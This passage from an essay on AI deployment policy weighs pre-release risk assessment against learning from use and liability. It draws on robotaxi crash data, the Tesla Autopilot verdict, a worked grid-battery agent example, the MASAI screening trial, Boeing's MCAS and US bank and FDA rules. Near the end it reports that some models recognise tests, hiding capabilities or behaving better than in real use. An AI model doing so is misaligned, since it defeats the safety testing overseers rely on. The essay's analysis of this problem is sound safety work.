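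Even with these limits, the evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often than people do is now strong, and it allows a rough estimate of the harm from delay. The company's figures imply that its cars drove roughly 100 million miles in the first half of 2026. If the rates from the IIHS study still held, pausing the cars for a month and returning all of that month's miles to human drivers would have caused about 20 extra injury crashes. The true number would be lower, because many of the miles were driven with nobody in the car.

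But this record comes from a system that Waymo assessed before deployment. The project began in 2009 and opened its driverless service to the public in 2020, in one city. The record supports releasing a well-tested system before it is perfect, but it doesn't show what would happen if a less careful company released an untested one.

### What only use can teach

Some faults arise only when people respond to a system. Zillow could not have learned from tests on past sales which owners would accept its offers. Penda Health discovered that clinicians were ignoring its tool's red warnings only after it had deployed the tool. For faults like these, *d* is close to zero, and a longer assessment would add to the delay without finding them.

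Companies and regulators learn very little from deployment, though, unless someone collects the results. Waymo is the only robotaxi company that publishes enough mileage for researchers to calculate a crash rate. Teoh and colleagues found 41 police-reportable crashes involving driverless Cruise cars, but without the mileage nobody can tell whether that is a lot. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president said that the present data system could not support continuous monitoring of a large expansion. A government that lets companies learn by deploying can reasonably require them to report their miles as well as their crashes.

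### The Benavides verdict

Dealing with harm afterwards also depends on courts making companies pay. A recent case against Tesla shows that this can work when the victims' injury is clear and the company has plenty of money.

On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using its Autopilot driver-assistance system. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour. It hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

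In August 2025 a federal jury found Tesla 33% at fault after a Model S on Autopilot killed a passerby. It ordered the company to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, according to 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), which relays an article from the electric-car site Electrek. The plaintiffs argued that the car should have had a block on using Autopilot on unsuitable roads, a camera to check that the driver was watching, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane.

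The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to overturn the verdict, or at least to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, which would reduce the total to about $170 million. Curley reported in *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* (2026) that in November Tesla was still urging the court to throw out the verdict, arguing that McGee's recklessness had caused the crash.

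Business groups supporting Tesla argue in the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) that such verdicts will make manufacturers abandon new safety features. They say that McGee had overridden the car's safety features by pressing the accelerator, that the three missing features were not standard in 2019, and that braking for hazards outside the lane can cause false stops. An association of plaintiffs' lawyers, which also has money at stake, replied that liability encourages companies to make safer products, according to Curley's *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation* (2026).

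The point about false stops is fair, but the claim about what was standard is weaker, because General Motors had sold a system with the first two features since 2017, although only on one model. If companies were liable only for falling short of industry custom, they would have little reason to improve on it.

Punitive damages of $200 million look less extreme if most injured people never win a case. Tesla's total bill is about 5.7 times the compensation, so if Tesla paid at that rate in about 18% of the cases in which it should pay, its payments would match the harm on average. Nobody knows the true percentage, and juries do not set punitive damages this way.

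The main weakness of liability here is that it is slow. The verdict came more than six years after the crash, and Tesla sold millions of cars in the meantime. The rules can also change while a case is under way. Electrek reported that a Florida bill to limit the liability of companies making these systems failed in committee in March 2026, but that its sponsor can reintroduce it. However, the trial did let a jury examine internal Tesla evidence that a regulator might never have requested.

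### Who takes the blame and who can pay

The jury left most of the fault with McGee, which is easy to defend because he took his eyes off the road and kept his foot on the accelerator. In other cases, the person nearest the machine is in what Madeleine Elish called the "moral crumple zone". The front of a car crumples to protect the people inside, while an operator who takes the blame protects the technology and the company behind it. Her examples included the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. Public accounts of both focused on the operators' mistakes and gave less attention to the design of the automation.

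Blaming the operator for an automated system's faults is unfair and weakens the incentive that liability should give the maker to fix them. A clinician who approves hundreds of automated recommendations a day usually knows less about the software's faults than its maker does, cannot redesign it, and could not personally pay for a serious injury. If the courts put two thirds of the fault on her, the maker has only a third of the incentive to fix the problem. After the Uber crash in Arizona, prosecutors charged the woman at the wheel and not the company. Robotaxis have no driver to blame, but a remote employee who gives a car one wrong answer could be blamed instead.

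Insurance can pay claims that a company can't, but some insurers are seeking to limit their cover for AI. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI from some business policies. AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusion at that time. Verisk, which writes standard wording for many American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI from January 2026. One of the insurers' worries is correlated failure, in which a single faulty model could produce thousands of claims at once.

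An exclusion affects large and small companies differently. A bank that loses its cover has to pay for any harm from its own funds, which may make it more careful. Suppose a start-up with £5 million in assets sells a tool that could do £20 million of harm. If an insurer covers the full amount and bases the premium on the risk, the start-up pays for all of the expected harm and can lower its premium by testing the tool. Without insurance, the start-up can lose only £5 million, and the victims receive no compensation for the other £15 million.

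Governments already require drivers to insure their cars, and they could also require insurance from companies that deploy risky systems. An insurer would then want evidence about a system before agreeing to cover it. Munich Re, a German reinsurer, has insured the performance of some AI models since 2018 and examines them first. Liability can therefore lead to assessment before deployment, if insurers can judge the risk.

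### Features that favour each approach

The argument for assessing risk before deployment is the stronger one when a fault could do great harm before anyone could stop it, when the victims may never learn that software harmed them, or when the company could not pay for the damage. It also becomes stronger when many organisations run the same version, because a fault missed beforehand will affect all of them. All of these conditions can apply to a grid controller, but fewer apply to a credit model, because a lender that finds it wrongly refused a loan can often still offer it.

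The case for earlier release is stronger when the existing process already does a lot of harm and staff can quickly notice a fault and switch the system off. Liability works best when injured people can identify the company responsible and the company can pay. A robotaxi service run by a large company in a few districts comes close to meeting these conditions, provided that the cars have first passed tests for the failures that kill people.

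A diagnostic tool falls between the two. A hospital could spend a few weeks testing it on its own patients' scans, which should expose the worst faults without much delay. The hospital could then start using the tool but keep its radiology posts for the first year, so it could still withdraw the tool if later diagnoses showed that disease was being missed.

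## How a pre-deployment risk assessment is carried out

Before deploying an automated system, an organisation can write down what the system is for, look for ways it could do harm, and collect evidence that the remaining risk is small enough to accept. For example, a hypothetical company owns 12 grid batteries, each of which can charge or discharge at 50 megawatts (MW). The company now schedules them with fixed-rule software and wants to replace it with an agent built on a language model. The agent would read weather forecasts, market notices and outage reports, use a price forecast from a machine-learning model, and send each battery a schedule, which the agent could revise every five minutes. The company expects the agent to earn £3 million a year more than the current software.

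### The use and the operating domain

The company starts by listing what the agent may and may not do. The agent may tell the company's own batteries when to charge and discharge, but it may not change their safety settings or trade on the company's behalf in any other way.

The company then defines the operating domain, the conditions under which it intends the agent to operate. The grid's frequency must be between 49.8 and 50.2 hertz, every battery reading must be less than ten minutes old, prices must be within the range of the past three years, and the grid operator must not have declared an emergency. Software can check each of these. A condition such as "normal market conditions" would be too vague, because nobody could tell whether it still held.

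A narrow domain makes safety easier to demonstrate but leaves the agent with less to do. For example, batteries earn most when prices are extreme, and the domain's price limit excludes some of those hours.

### A checklist of risks

The company could begin its search for hazards with the taxonomy in *The Risks of Machine Learning Systems* (Tan, Taeihagh and Baxter, 2022), which draws on earlier lists, research and news reports. First-order risks come from choices made while conceiving, designing and building the system. They can lead to second-order risks, such as harm to safety, privacy or the environment, when the system interacts with the real world. The questions below apply the first-order risks to the batteries.

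| First-order risk | Question about the battery agent |
|---|---|
| Application | How many people could a bad schedule affect? |
| Misapplication | Could a trader use the agent to manipulate prices? |
| Training data | Do the price records include a cold week without wind? |
| Algorithm | Can staff tell how uncertain a price forecast is? |
| Robustness | What does the agent do when a price is missing or absurd? |
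| Design and implementation | Do the agent and the batteries handle clock changes in the same way? |
| Control | How quickly can staff override a schedule? |
| Emergent behaviour | Could the agent develop a strategy that nobody intended? |

Tan and colleagues also list factors that make an application riskier. One is that people cannot opt out, which is true of the homes on this grid. Another is the lack of a relevant measure of performance. The company measures its income every day, but it does not measure the strain its schedules put on the grid.

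Older software checklists would have missed much of this because they mostly cover risks to the organisation developing the software. Tan and colleagues found that only one of the 12 risks in one list concerned users, society or the environment, and only two of the 64 in another concerned users. Their own taxonomy does not include a method for rating a risk once a team has found it. It also does not show how a particular schedule could cause a blackout, which is the purpose of a hazard analysis.

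### Two kinds of hazard analysis

Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), which the US military developed in the 1940s, starts with the parts of a system. For each part, engineers list the ways it can fail and the effects of each failure. A battery's temperature sensor, for instance, might stick at 25°C, so the cooling never starts and the cells overheat. Engineers traditionally score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, then multiply the three scores.

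Multiplying the scores can rank a nuisance (3 × 6 × 5 = 90) above a disaster (10 × 1 × 4 = 40). The car industry's 2019 handbook replaced multiplication with tables that give priority to severity.

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), developed by the engineer Nancy Leveson and colleagues at MIT, starts with the losses people want to avoid, such as a blackout or a fire. Analysts then draw the chain of control, which here runs from the grid operator through the company's control room and the agent to the batteries, and the information that flows back. For each command, they consider four ways it could be unsafe.

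| How a command can be unsafe | Example with the command "charge" |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it when needed | The agent leaves a battery empty that it has promised as emergency reserve |
| Someone gives it when it is dangerous | The agent charges the batteries during a power shortage |
| It comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order | All 12 batteries switch from discharging to charging in the same second |
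| It stops too soon or lasts too long | A battery keeps charging after its readings have stopped arriving |

The simultaneous switch is the most serious of these. The fleet goes from supplying 600 MW to drawing 600 MW, which has the same effect on the grid as suddenly losing 1,200 MW of generation. If the grid is guaranteed to have reserves only for a 1,000 MW loss, the switch could cause a blackout. Any sharp price drop could trigger the switch, even if the forecast is right, every battery responds as instructed and the company makes money.

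| Hazard | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|
| A temperature sensor sticks and a battery overheats | Finds it, because the sensor is on the list of parts | Can miss it unless someone asks why a controller would treat a hot battery as cool |
| A cooling pump wears out | Finds it and can use data on how often pumps fail | Gives no estimate of how often |
| All 12 batteries reverse at once | Tends to miss it, because no part has failed | Finds it as a badly timed command |
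| Staff wrongly believe that the old software has taken over | Tends to miss it | Finds it by tracing what information reaches the control room |

FMEA and STPA differ less in practice than this table suggests. When Sulaman and colleagues applied both to a car's collision-avoidance system in a 2019 case study, they found most types of hazard with either method. They found more single-component failures with FMEA, and more problems in software and in the system as a whole with STPA. A company that can afford it should use both, preferably with separate teams.

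### Likelihood, severity and limits

The company next estimates how often each hazard would occur and how much harm it would do. Suppose simulations show that the agent would reverse the whole fleet at once about four times a year. The grid usually has more than its minimum reserve, so perhaps one reversal in 200 would cause a blackout, at a cost of £500 million. The expected harm is

4 × 1/200 × £500 million = £10 million a year,

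which is more than three times what the agent would add to the company's income.

The company can prevent this by limiting how fast the fleet's total output may change. At 100 MW a minute, a full reversal takes 12 minutes, which gives the grid operator time to bring in other power stations. If the limit costs £200,000 a year in lost income, it is clearly worth having. Nobody knows that the figure is one in 200, but the estimate only has to be good enough to choose between the options, and even at one in 2,000 the expected harm would be £1 million a year, five times the cost of the limit.

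A separate program with fixed rules should enforce the limit, and the agent should have no access to the program's settings. The company can then test the program thoroughly without having to predict what the agent will do.

The company has to plan the fallback just as carefully. If the agent leaves its operating domain while the batteries are discharging, switching them all off would remove 600 MW at once. It is safer to reduce their output over six minutes and then hand control to the old software. This works only if the company keeps the old software running and its staff practise the handover.

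### How many trials show that a failure is rare

A run of successful tests says something about how rare a failure is, and the calculation is short. Let *p* be the chance of failure in each trial. If the trials are independent, the chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*).

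The logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is about −*p*. The bound is therefore

*p* ≈ 3/*n*,

which statisticians call the rule of three. If the battery agent runs for 90 days without producing a dangerous schedule, the upper bound is 3/90, or 3.3% a day. Three months of perfect results are consistent with a dangerous schedule every month.

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from RAND, applied the same formula to self-driving cars. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so *p* is 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per mile. To show with 95% confidence that a car is no worse, it would have to drive

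*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years. A single death along the way would raise the distance to about 435 million miles.

Less serious events are far easier to measure because they are more common.

| What the test has to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
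|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no worse than for human drivers, if no failures occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million | 51 million |
| A car that is 20% safer than human drivers really is safer (with an 80% chance of success) | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

These distances apply when test-driving is the only evidence. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, on a mailing list for safety engineers, Jones (2025) quotes Lorenzo Strigini, who points out that the calculation also assumes that neither the system nor its use changes. Waymo's cars have now covered about 270 million miles, but while carrying passengers, in a growing number of cities and with software that the company kept updating. As RAND concluded, test-driving alone still cannot show, before release, that a car causes fewer deaths than human drivers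 do.

### Simulation, shadow mode and staged release

Simulation lets the company test conditions that are too rare or too dangerous to wait for. The company can replay old weather and prices, cut off a battery's data, or give the agent a false outage report. If 10,000 simulated days pass without a dangerous schedule, the upper bound on the rate of dangerous schedules is about one every nine years, by the rule of three. That bound applies only to days like the simulated ones, and the simulator's developers may have left out the same conditions as the agent's developers.

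In shadow mode, the agent receives live data and writes schedules, but the batteries continue to follow the old software. This exposes the agent to late readings, misspelt notices and other everyday faults that simulators rarely include. Staff can study each schedule that differs from the old software's. They need to keep a simulated copy of each battery, because after an hour or so the real battery's charge will differ from what the agent planned. Shadow mode can't show how the agent's sales would affect the market price, because the 600 MW it schedules is never sold.

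Releasing the agent in stages lets the company see the response to it while keeping the harm small. The company might let the agent run one battery for three months, then four batteries, then eight, then all 12. A mistake with one battery changes the load on the grid by at most 100 MW. The company should decide beforehand what would make it stop or go back a stage, because managers who have already spent money on the agent will want to continue.

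The early stages would not reveal the danger of a simultaneous reversal. Eight batteries can change the load by at most 800 MW, which the grid's reserves cover, so the company could complete three stages without incident and cause a blackout in the fourth. The company has to identify this danger through analysis and test the limit on the rate of change before the fleet is large enough to need that limit.

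### The safety case

A safety case combines this work into a written argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It has a main claim, smaller claims that together support it, evidence for each, and an explanation of why the evidence is sufficient. A good safety case also lists what would prove it wrong. Here the main claim might be that the agent is acceptably safe to schedule these 12 batteries within its operating domain for the next year.

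| Supporting claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The company has found the serious hazards | FMEA, STPA and an outside engineer's review | A near miss of a kind that nobody listed |
| The limits work whatever the agent does | Tests with deliberately dangerous schedules | A way for the agent to change the settings |
| The fallback works | Regular drills on live batteries | The company stops maintaining the old software |
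| Staff will know when the agent leaves its domain | Alarms tested with false and missing data | A change that none of the readings capture |

The main claim is less certain than any of the four claims that support it, because it depends on all of them. If each of the four has a 95% chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that all four are true is about 81%.

A safety case can also become mere paperwork. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after mid-air refuelling, and all 14 people on board died. Engineers had recently completed a safety case for the aircraft, but it missed the danger. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for decades. So the person who approves the battery agent should be from outside the project, and should have someone look for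 flaws in its safety case first. They should also compare the agent's risk with that of the present software, which may never have had a safety case.

### The MASAI trial

When failures are common enough to count, a randomised trial gives much better evidence than any written argument. The Swedish MASAI trial of breast screening, among the best examples for AI, randomly assigned 105,934 women to either AI-supported screening or the usual reading by two radiologists.

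Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) report in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* that the software chose which scans needed a second radiologist and marked suspicious areas on scans with a risk score of 8 or more out of 10. Radiologists in the trial were told to examine each scan before turning on the marks, which should have reduced automation bias, although they could see the score from the start. As a fallback, the 342 scans that the software failed to analyse received the usual reading.

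The researchers chose the size of the trial based on their main outcome, interval cancers, which are found between screenings. They decided in advance that the rate of these cancers could be at most 20% higher with AI than without it, and calculated that they would need 100,000 women to test this. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported the result in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*.

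| | AI-supported | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers detected per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

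The rate of interval cancers in the AI group was 0.88 times the rate in the other group, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end is below the limit of 1.20, so the trial narrowly met its test. The result is also consistent with an 18% increase, so the trial does not establish a reduction in interval cancers, although Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) describes a 12% reduction.

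A radiologist quoted by Science Media Centre Spain noted that the MASAI trial took place in one country, with one AI system, one type of machine and fairly experienced radiologists. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the trial also did not measure deaths from breast cancer. In another trial, where AI replaced one of the two radiologists, detection rose by only 4%. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a 2026 review, combined these two trials with a Korean one but advised readers not to use the combined figure, because the three were designed to answer different questions. A hospital that uses the same software in a different procedure therefore can't assume it will get MASAI's results.

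The trial was also slow. The women had their scans in 2021 and 2022, but the main result didn't appear until January 2026, when the software version used in it was nearly five years old.

### Boeing's assessment of MCAS

Boeing's assessment of the Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) shows how one wrong assumption can undermine a formal procedure. MCAS was fixed-rule software on the 737 MAX airliner that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated it was too high. Courthouse News reported that MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time. False readings caused it to push the nose down repeatedly on a flight in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, and 346 people died.

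Boeing had rated a mistaken activation of MCAS as "major" in normal flight, two grades below "catastrophic", because it expected the pilots to notice and correct the problem. A higher rating would have ruled out a design that depended on one sensor, since American rules do not allow a single failure to have a catastrophic effect.

Boeing assumed that pilots would respond to an MCAS malfunction in about four seconds. According to House Transportation Committee Democrats (2020), who investigated the crashes, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and called the condition "catastrophic". Fortune (2020) reported that an employee asked in an email that November whether the company should raise the risk rating. CBS News found that six internal reports over several years mentioned the slow reaction, but Boeing told neither the regulator nor its customers.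 Most pilots did not know that MCAS existed.

Boeing took the four-second assumption from official guidance, so it was following the rules. Peter DeFazio, who chaired the House committee, complained that both Boeing and the regulator had found the certification "compliant", according to AirlineGeeks' *U.S. House Condemns Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX Disasters*.

The simulator tests were also too easy. In the accidents, the faulty sensor triggered MCAS and set off several alarms at once. According to Aerospace America, Boeing had not tested how pilots would respond to all the alarms together. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) found that the crews did not react as the assessment had assumed. An FMEA would list the faulty sensor, but its estimate of the effect would be wrong if the engineers assumed the pilot had only one problem to solve.

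During development, Boeing had also increased how far MCAS could move the tail at one time, from about 0.6 degrees to 2.5. In the *JATR Report to FAA Oct 2019*, an international panel asked whether poor communication helped explain why nobody dealt with the consequences of making a fairly benign system aggressive. The panel endorsed the principle that engineers should remove a hazard through design before relying on pilots to handle it. The battery company follows this principle by limiting how fast the fleet can change, instead of asking staff to watch for a sudden reversal.

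### Testing language-model agents

The battery agent raises some difficulties that MCAS did not, because it can respond differently to the same input. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) explain in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* that a test may pass once and fail the next time even though nobody has changed the agent. A day may also have many acceptable schedules, so testers can't compare the agent's answer with a single correct one. They have to specify properties that every acceptable schedule shares, such as keeping the promised reserve.

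The company therefore has to repeat each test, but it also needs many different scenarios. Suppose it runs 20 scenarios 15 times each and sees no failures. If the agent always fails in certain kinds of situation, repeating a scenario adds no information about how common those situations are. The company has tested only 20 situations, and the 95% upper bound on the share in which the agent fails is about 14%. Treating all 300 runs as independent would put that bound at 1%, by the rule of three.

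Testers should also examine the steps the agent took, because an agent that ignores a warning about old data but happens to produce a good schedule would pass a test of its output alone. Huo and colleagues report that developers often inspect these steps when something goes wrong but rarely turn the checks into automatic tests. There is no widely accepted standard for how much testing an agent needs.

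A new version of the language model makes much of the evidence out of date. If the supplier replaces the model every year, the company cannot collect more than 365 days of experience with one version. Even if there are no failures in that time, the upper bound on the failure rate is still about one dangerous schedule every four months. The company can ask the supplier to keep a version available for longer and rerun its tests before switching, but the new version should still go back to shadow mode.

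Some models can also tell when someone is testing them. Casper and Mindermann (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, report the view of more than 100 contributors from 13 countries that this has become a serious problem for safety testing. A model may hide what it can do or behave better than it would in use. If an agent recognises a share *a* of its tests and never misbehaves in those, only *n*(1 − *a*) of the *n* tests provide evidence, and the upper bound becomes

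3 / [*n*(1 − *a*)].

With 300 clean tests, the bound is 1% if the agent recognises none of them as tests and 10% if it recognises 90% of them. If it recognises them all, running more tests won't help. The company is unlikely to know what share the agent recognises.

Shadow mode should make it harder for an agent to tell that it is being tested, because the data are real, but the agent might still notice that the batteries never follow its schedules. The limit on the rate of change is more dependable because it works even if the agent behaves differently than it did in testing.

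### What no prior assessment can establish

Two teams that list hazards separately can estimate how many they have both missed, although no assessment can prove that a list is complete. Suppose one team finds 20 hazards, the other finds 15, and 12 are on both lists. The second team has then found 60% of the first team's hazards. If it also found 60% of all hazards, there are 15 / 0.6 = 25 in total. The teams have found 23 between them, so about two remain. The true number is probably higher, because a hazard that is hard for one team to see is usually hard for the other as well.

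The company also can't test for risks that depend on what other people decide later. If the agent makes money, four more battery owners on the same grid may buy it. Each would keep to its own limit of 100 MW a minute, but the five fleets together could change the load by 500 MW a minute, a correlated failure that testing one fleet can't reveal. Staff will also change how they work once they trust the agent, and drills before release can't show what they will do after two years without an incident.

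Even a perfect estimate of the risk would not determine whether it is acceptable. Suppose everyone agreed that the agent adds one chance in 10,000 a year of a blackout. The company receives the extra income, while people who depend on electric medical equipment at home bear some of the worst risk, and testing can't determine whether this is fair. The company can, however, put an end date on its approval and list the events that would reopen the assessment sooner, such as a new model version, a thirteenth battery or a neighbour starting to use the same agent.

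## What each sector's rules require before deployment

An American company might be able to skip most of the battery assessment without breaking any law. How much it must do depends on its sector and on how the law classifies its software. A company that breaks a binding rule can face a fine, a recall or a ban. Guidance describes what a regulator considers good practice, and an organisation can usually depart from it without penalty.

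### Banks

The main American guidance on bank models is *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve issued it on 17 April with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits. It replaced guidance from 2011, and the agencies expect it to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets.

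The central step is validation, in which the bank examines the model's design and assumptions, compares its outputs with real outcomes, and decides what the model is fit for. The people who challenge the model should be independent enough to stay objective and have enough influence to get it changed. If a vendor withholds its code, the bank should still validate the product.

Validation "generally occurs prior to a model's first use". A bank with an urgent need can use a model before validating it, but it should tell the people who rely on the model about the model's limitations and consider controls such as restricting its use. This exception is reasonable because a bank facing a new kind of scam may lose more by waiting than by using an imperfect fraud model. But the agencies set no deadline for finishing a late validation, so a temporary exception could last a long time.

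The guidance in SR 26-2 is not enforceable. The agencies state that a bank will not face supervisory criticism for failing to follow it, although they can act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. The guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI, which the agencies call "novel and rapidly evolving", and leaves each bank to choose suitable controls for these systems under its general risk management. It therefore covers a conventional credit score but not an AI agent that can move money. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the agencies planned to ask banks and others for information about these newer systems.

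The OCC went further on 4 November with a framework for its own examiners, *Super Intelligence* (2026), named after the US government's new term for AI. It has four illustrative risk tiers. According to Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026), the lowest covers tools that people control and that expose no customer or financial data, while the highest covers systems with significant autonomy that could affect customers or the bank's finances. A simple rule-based agent that can start transactions might therefore be riskier than a sophisticated model that drafts internal documents, an OCC example reported in the National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems*.

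Examiners may check whether a human reviewer has the time, information and authority to stop an action. They may also ask for more than a single validation, because a supplier's update or a new prompt can change how an agent behaves, as Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) points out. But the framework creates no new requirements, and the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it. (The OCC prepared it with the help of AI, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026).)

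In June, Reuters reported that examiners wanted banks to map their use of AI in lending, identity checks and sanctions screening, and to say whether they had kill switches (CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*). By October, all three agencies were asking what limits banks place on agents, who approves the agents' actions, whether the bank can audit their decisions and how it would shut the agents down, according to unnamed sources in Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026). The sources said the regulators were still gathering information and were not telling banks what to do.

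### International practices and binding financial law

The Financial Stability Board published the final version of its 12 sound practices for AI on 15 October. Four concern the whole organisation, including board oversight and accountability for each system. Six apply to each use of AI, from the initial risk assessment, through model choice, data, explainability and testing, to human oversight. The last two cover cyber risks and outside suppliers. Firms can apply fewer of the practices if they are small or the use is low-risk.

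The final version is stricter about agents than the June draft. Firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask a person for approval, according to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*. The Board also dropped its advice to treat AI as "synthetic employees" and now warns that agents may interpret goals in unexpected ways. That is an improvement, because a manager who thinks of an agent as a new employee may expect it to notice when an instruction makes no sense.

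The practices are voluntary, but Skadden expects them to influence supervisors (*The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption*, 2026). The Global Financial Markets Association, an industry body, objected in advance to turning them into prescriptive rules (GFMA, 2026).

Binding law applies to a few kinds of financial software. EU firms must test a trading algorithm before they deploy or substantially update it, and must be able to cancel all its orders at once. American brokers must have controls that catch erroneous orders before they reach the market. Knight Capital paid a $12 million penalty in 2013 for breaking this rule, among other failures.

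In Britain and the EU, a bank needs its supervisor's permission before it uses its own credit-risk model to calculate how much capital it must hold. It needs no equivalent permission for a model that only refuses loans. American lenders must give applicants specific reasons for a refusal, however complex the model, but this duty applies after the decision.

### Medical devices and their updates

American law is much stricter about software that counts as a medical device. Before selling most devices of moderate or high risk, the maker must submit evidence to the FDA. The usual route, 510(k), requires the maker to show that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. IDx-DR, the eye-screening software, used the De Novo route, which is for new kinds of device with low to moderate risk. The highest-risk devices need premarket approval, which generally requires clinical evidence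 of safety and effectiveness.

Most AI devices have used the 510(k) route, so a maker can often compare its device with an older product instead of running a trial to test whether patients do better. Selling a device without the authorisation it needs is illegal. The FDA can send a warning letter, seize the product or ask a court to stop its sale.

Software changes more often than most devices, and a maker normally needs a new review for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A 2022 law lets makers ask the FDA to approve a plan for certain changes in advance. The plan describes the changes, explains how the maker will test each one, and assesses their benefits and risks. For example, if the plan covers retraining a scan-reading tool on images from a new scanner, the maker can release the retrained version without another review if that version passes the tests in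 the plan. A change outside the plan may need a new submission.

This is a good answer to the objection that software that keeps changing can't be assessed in advance. It works best when the maker controls the updates, but a company that rents a language model doesn't control updates to that model.

### Decision-support software

In 2016, Congress excluded some software for clinicians from the definition of a medical device. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) notes that this software must not analyse medical images or signals. It must support a health professional's decision and let the professional review the basis for its recommendation, so that they need not rely mainly on the software. The FDA does not review software that meets all these criteria.

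The FDA loosened its interpretation in January 2026. Its 2022 guidance treated software as a device if it gave one specific recommendation instead of a list of options. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) replaced that guidance. The agency no longer intends to enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other criteria. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) gives the example of software that suggests a specific approved drug based on a patient's symptoms and history.

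The software still fails the legal test for exemption, as the FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* explains. The FDA has only chosen not to act, and it could reverse that decision without a new law. It also hasn't defined "clinically appropriate", according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), so in practice the developer first judges whether its own product needs review.

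Lawyers disagree about software used for urgent decisions. One National Law Review article reports that the FDA removed time-critical use as a reason for failing the third criterion, while another predicts that device rules will still apply to software that issues time-critical instructions. Both could be right, because a separate criterion requires that a doctor be able to review the basis for a recommendation, and a doctor with seconds to act can hardly do that.

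The exemption assumes that clinicians can and do check the software's recommendations, which the mammography experiment gives reason to doubt. The exemption does not cover software that reads scans, but there is little reason to think that doctors check a suggested drug more carefully than a suggested reading of a scan. The FDA made the January changes without asking for public comment, according to a third National Law Review article.

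Epic's original sepsis model was widely used without FDA authorisation before the Michigan researchers exposed its weaknesses. An FDA review might not have caught the problem with the model's label, but it would have required Epic to submit evidence before deployment.

### Generative AI in medicine

The FDA has not yet decided how to review medical devices built on generative AI. A discussion paper it announced in August, FDA (2026), ranks risk by how independently the device acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. A heart-risk score would rank as lower risk than software that prescribes a drug by itself.

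The paper also explores evaluating these devices somewhat as medical schools and hospitals evaluate doctors. The maker would first test the device's knowledge, communication and safety on standard tasks, then confirm that it works in realistic conditions. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes possible evidence for the second stage, ranging from old patient records and shadow mode to a randomised trial. The analogy is limited because a doctor who passes an exam is likely to have the ordinary abilities that the exam doesn't test, but a language model may lack them.

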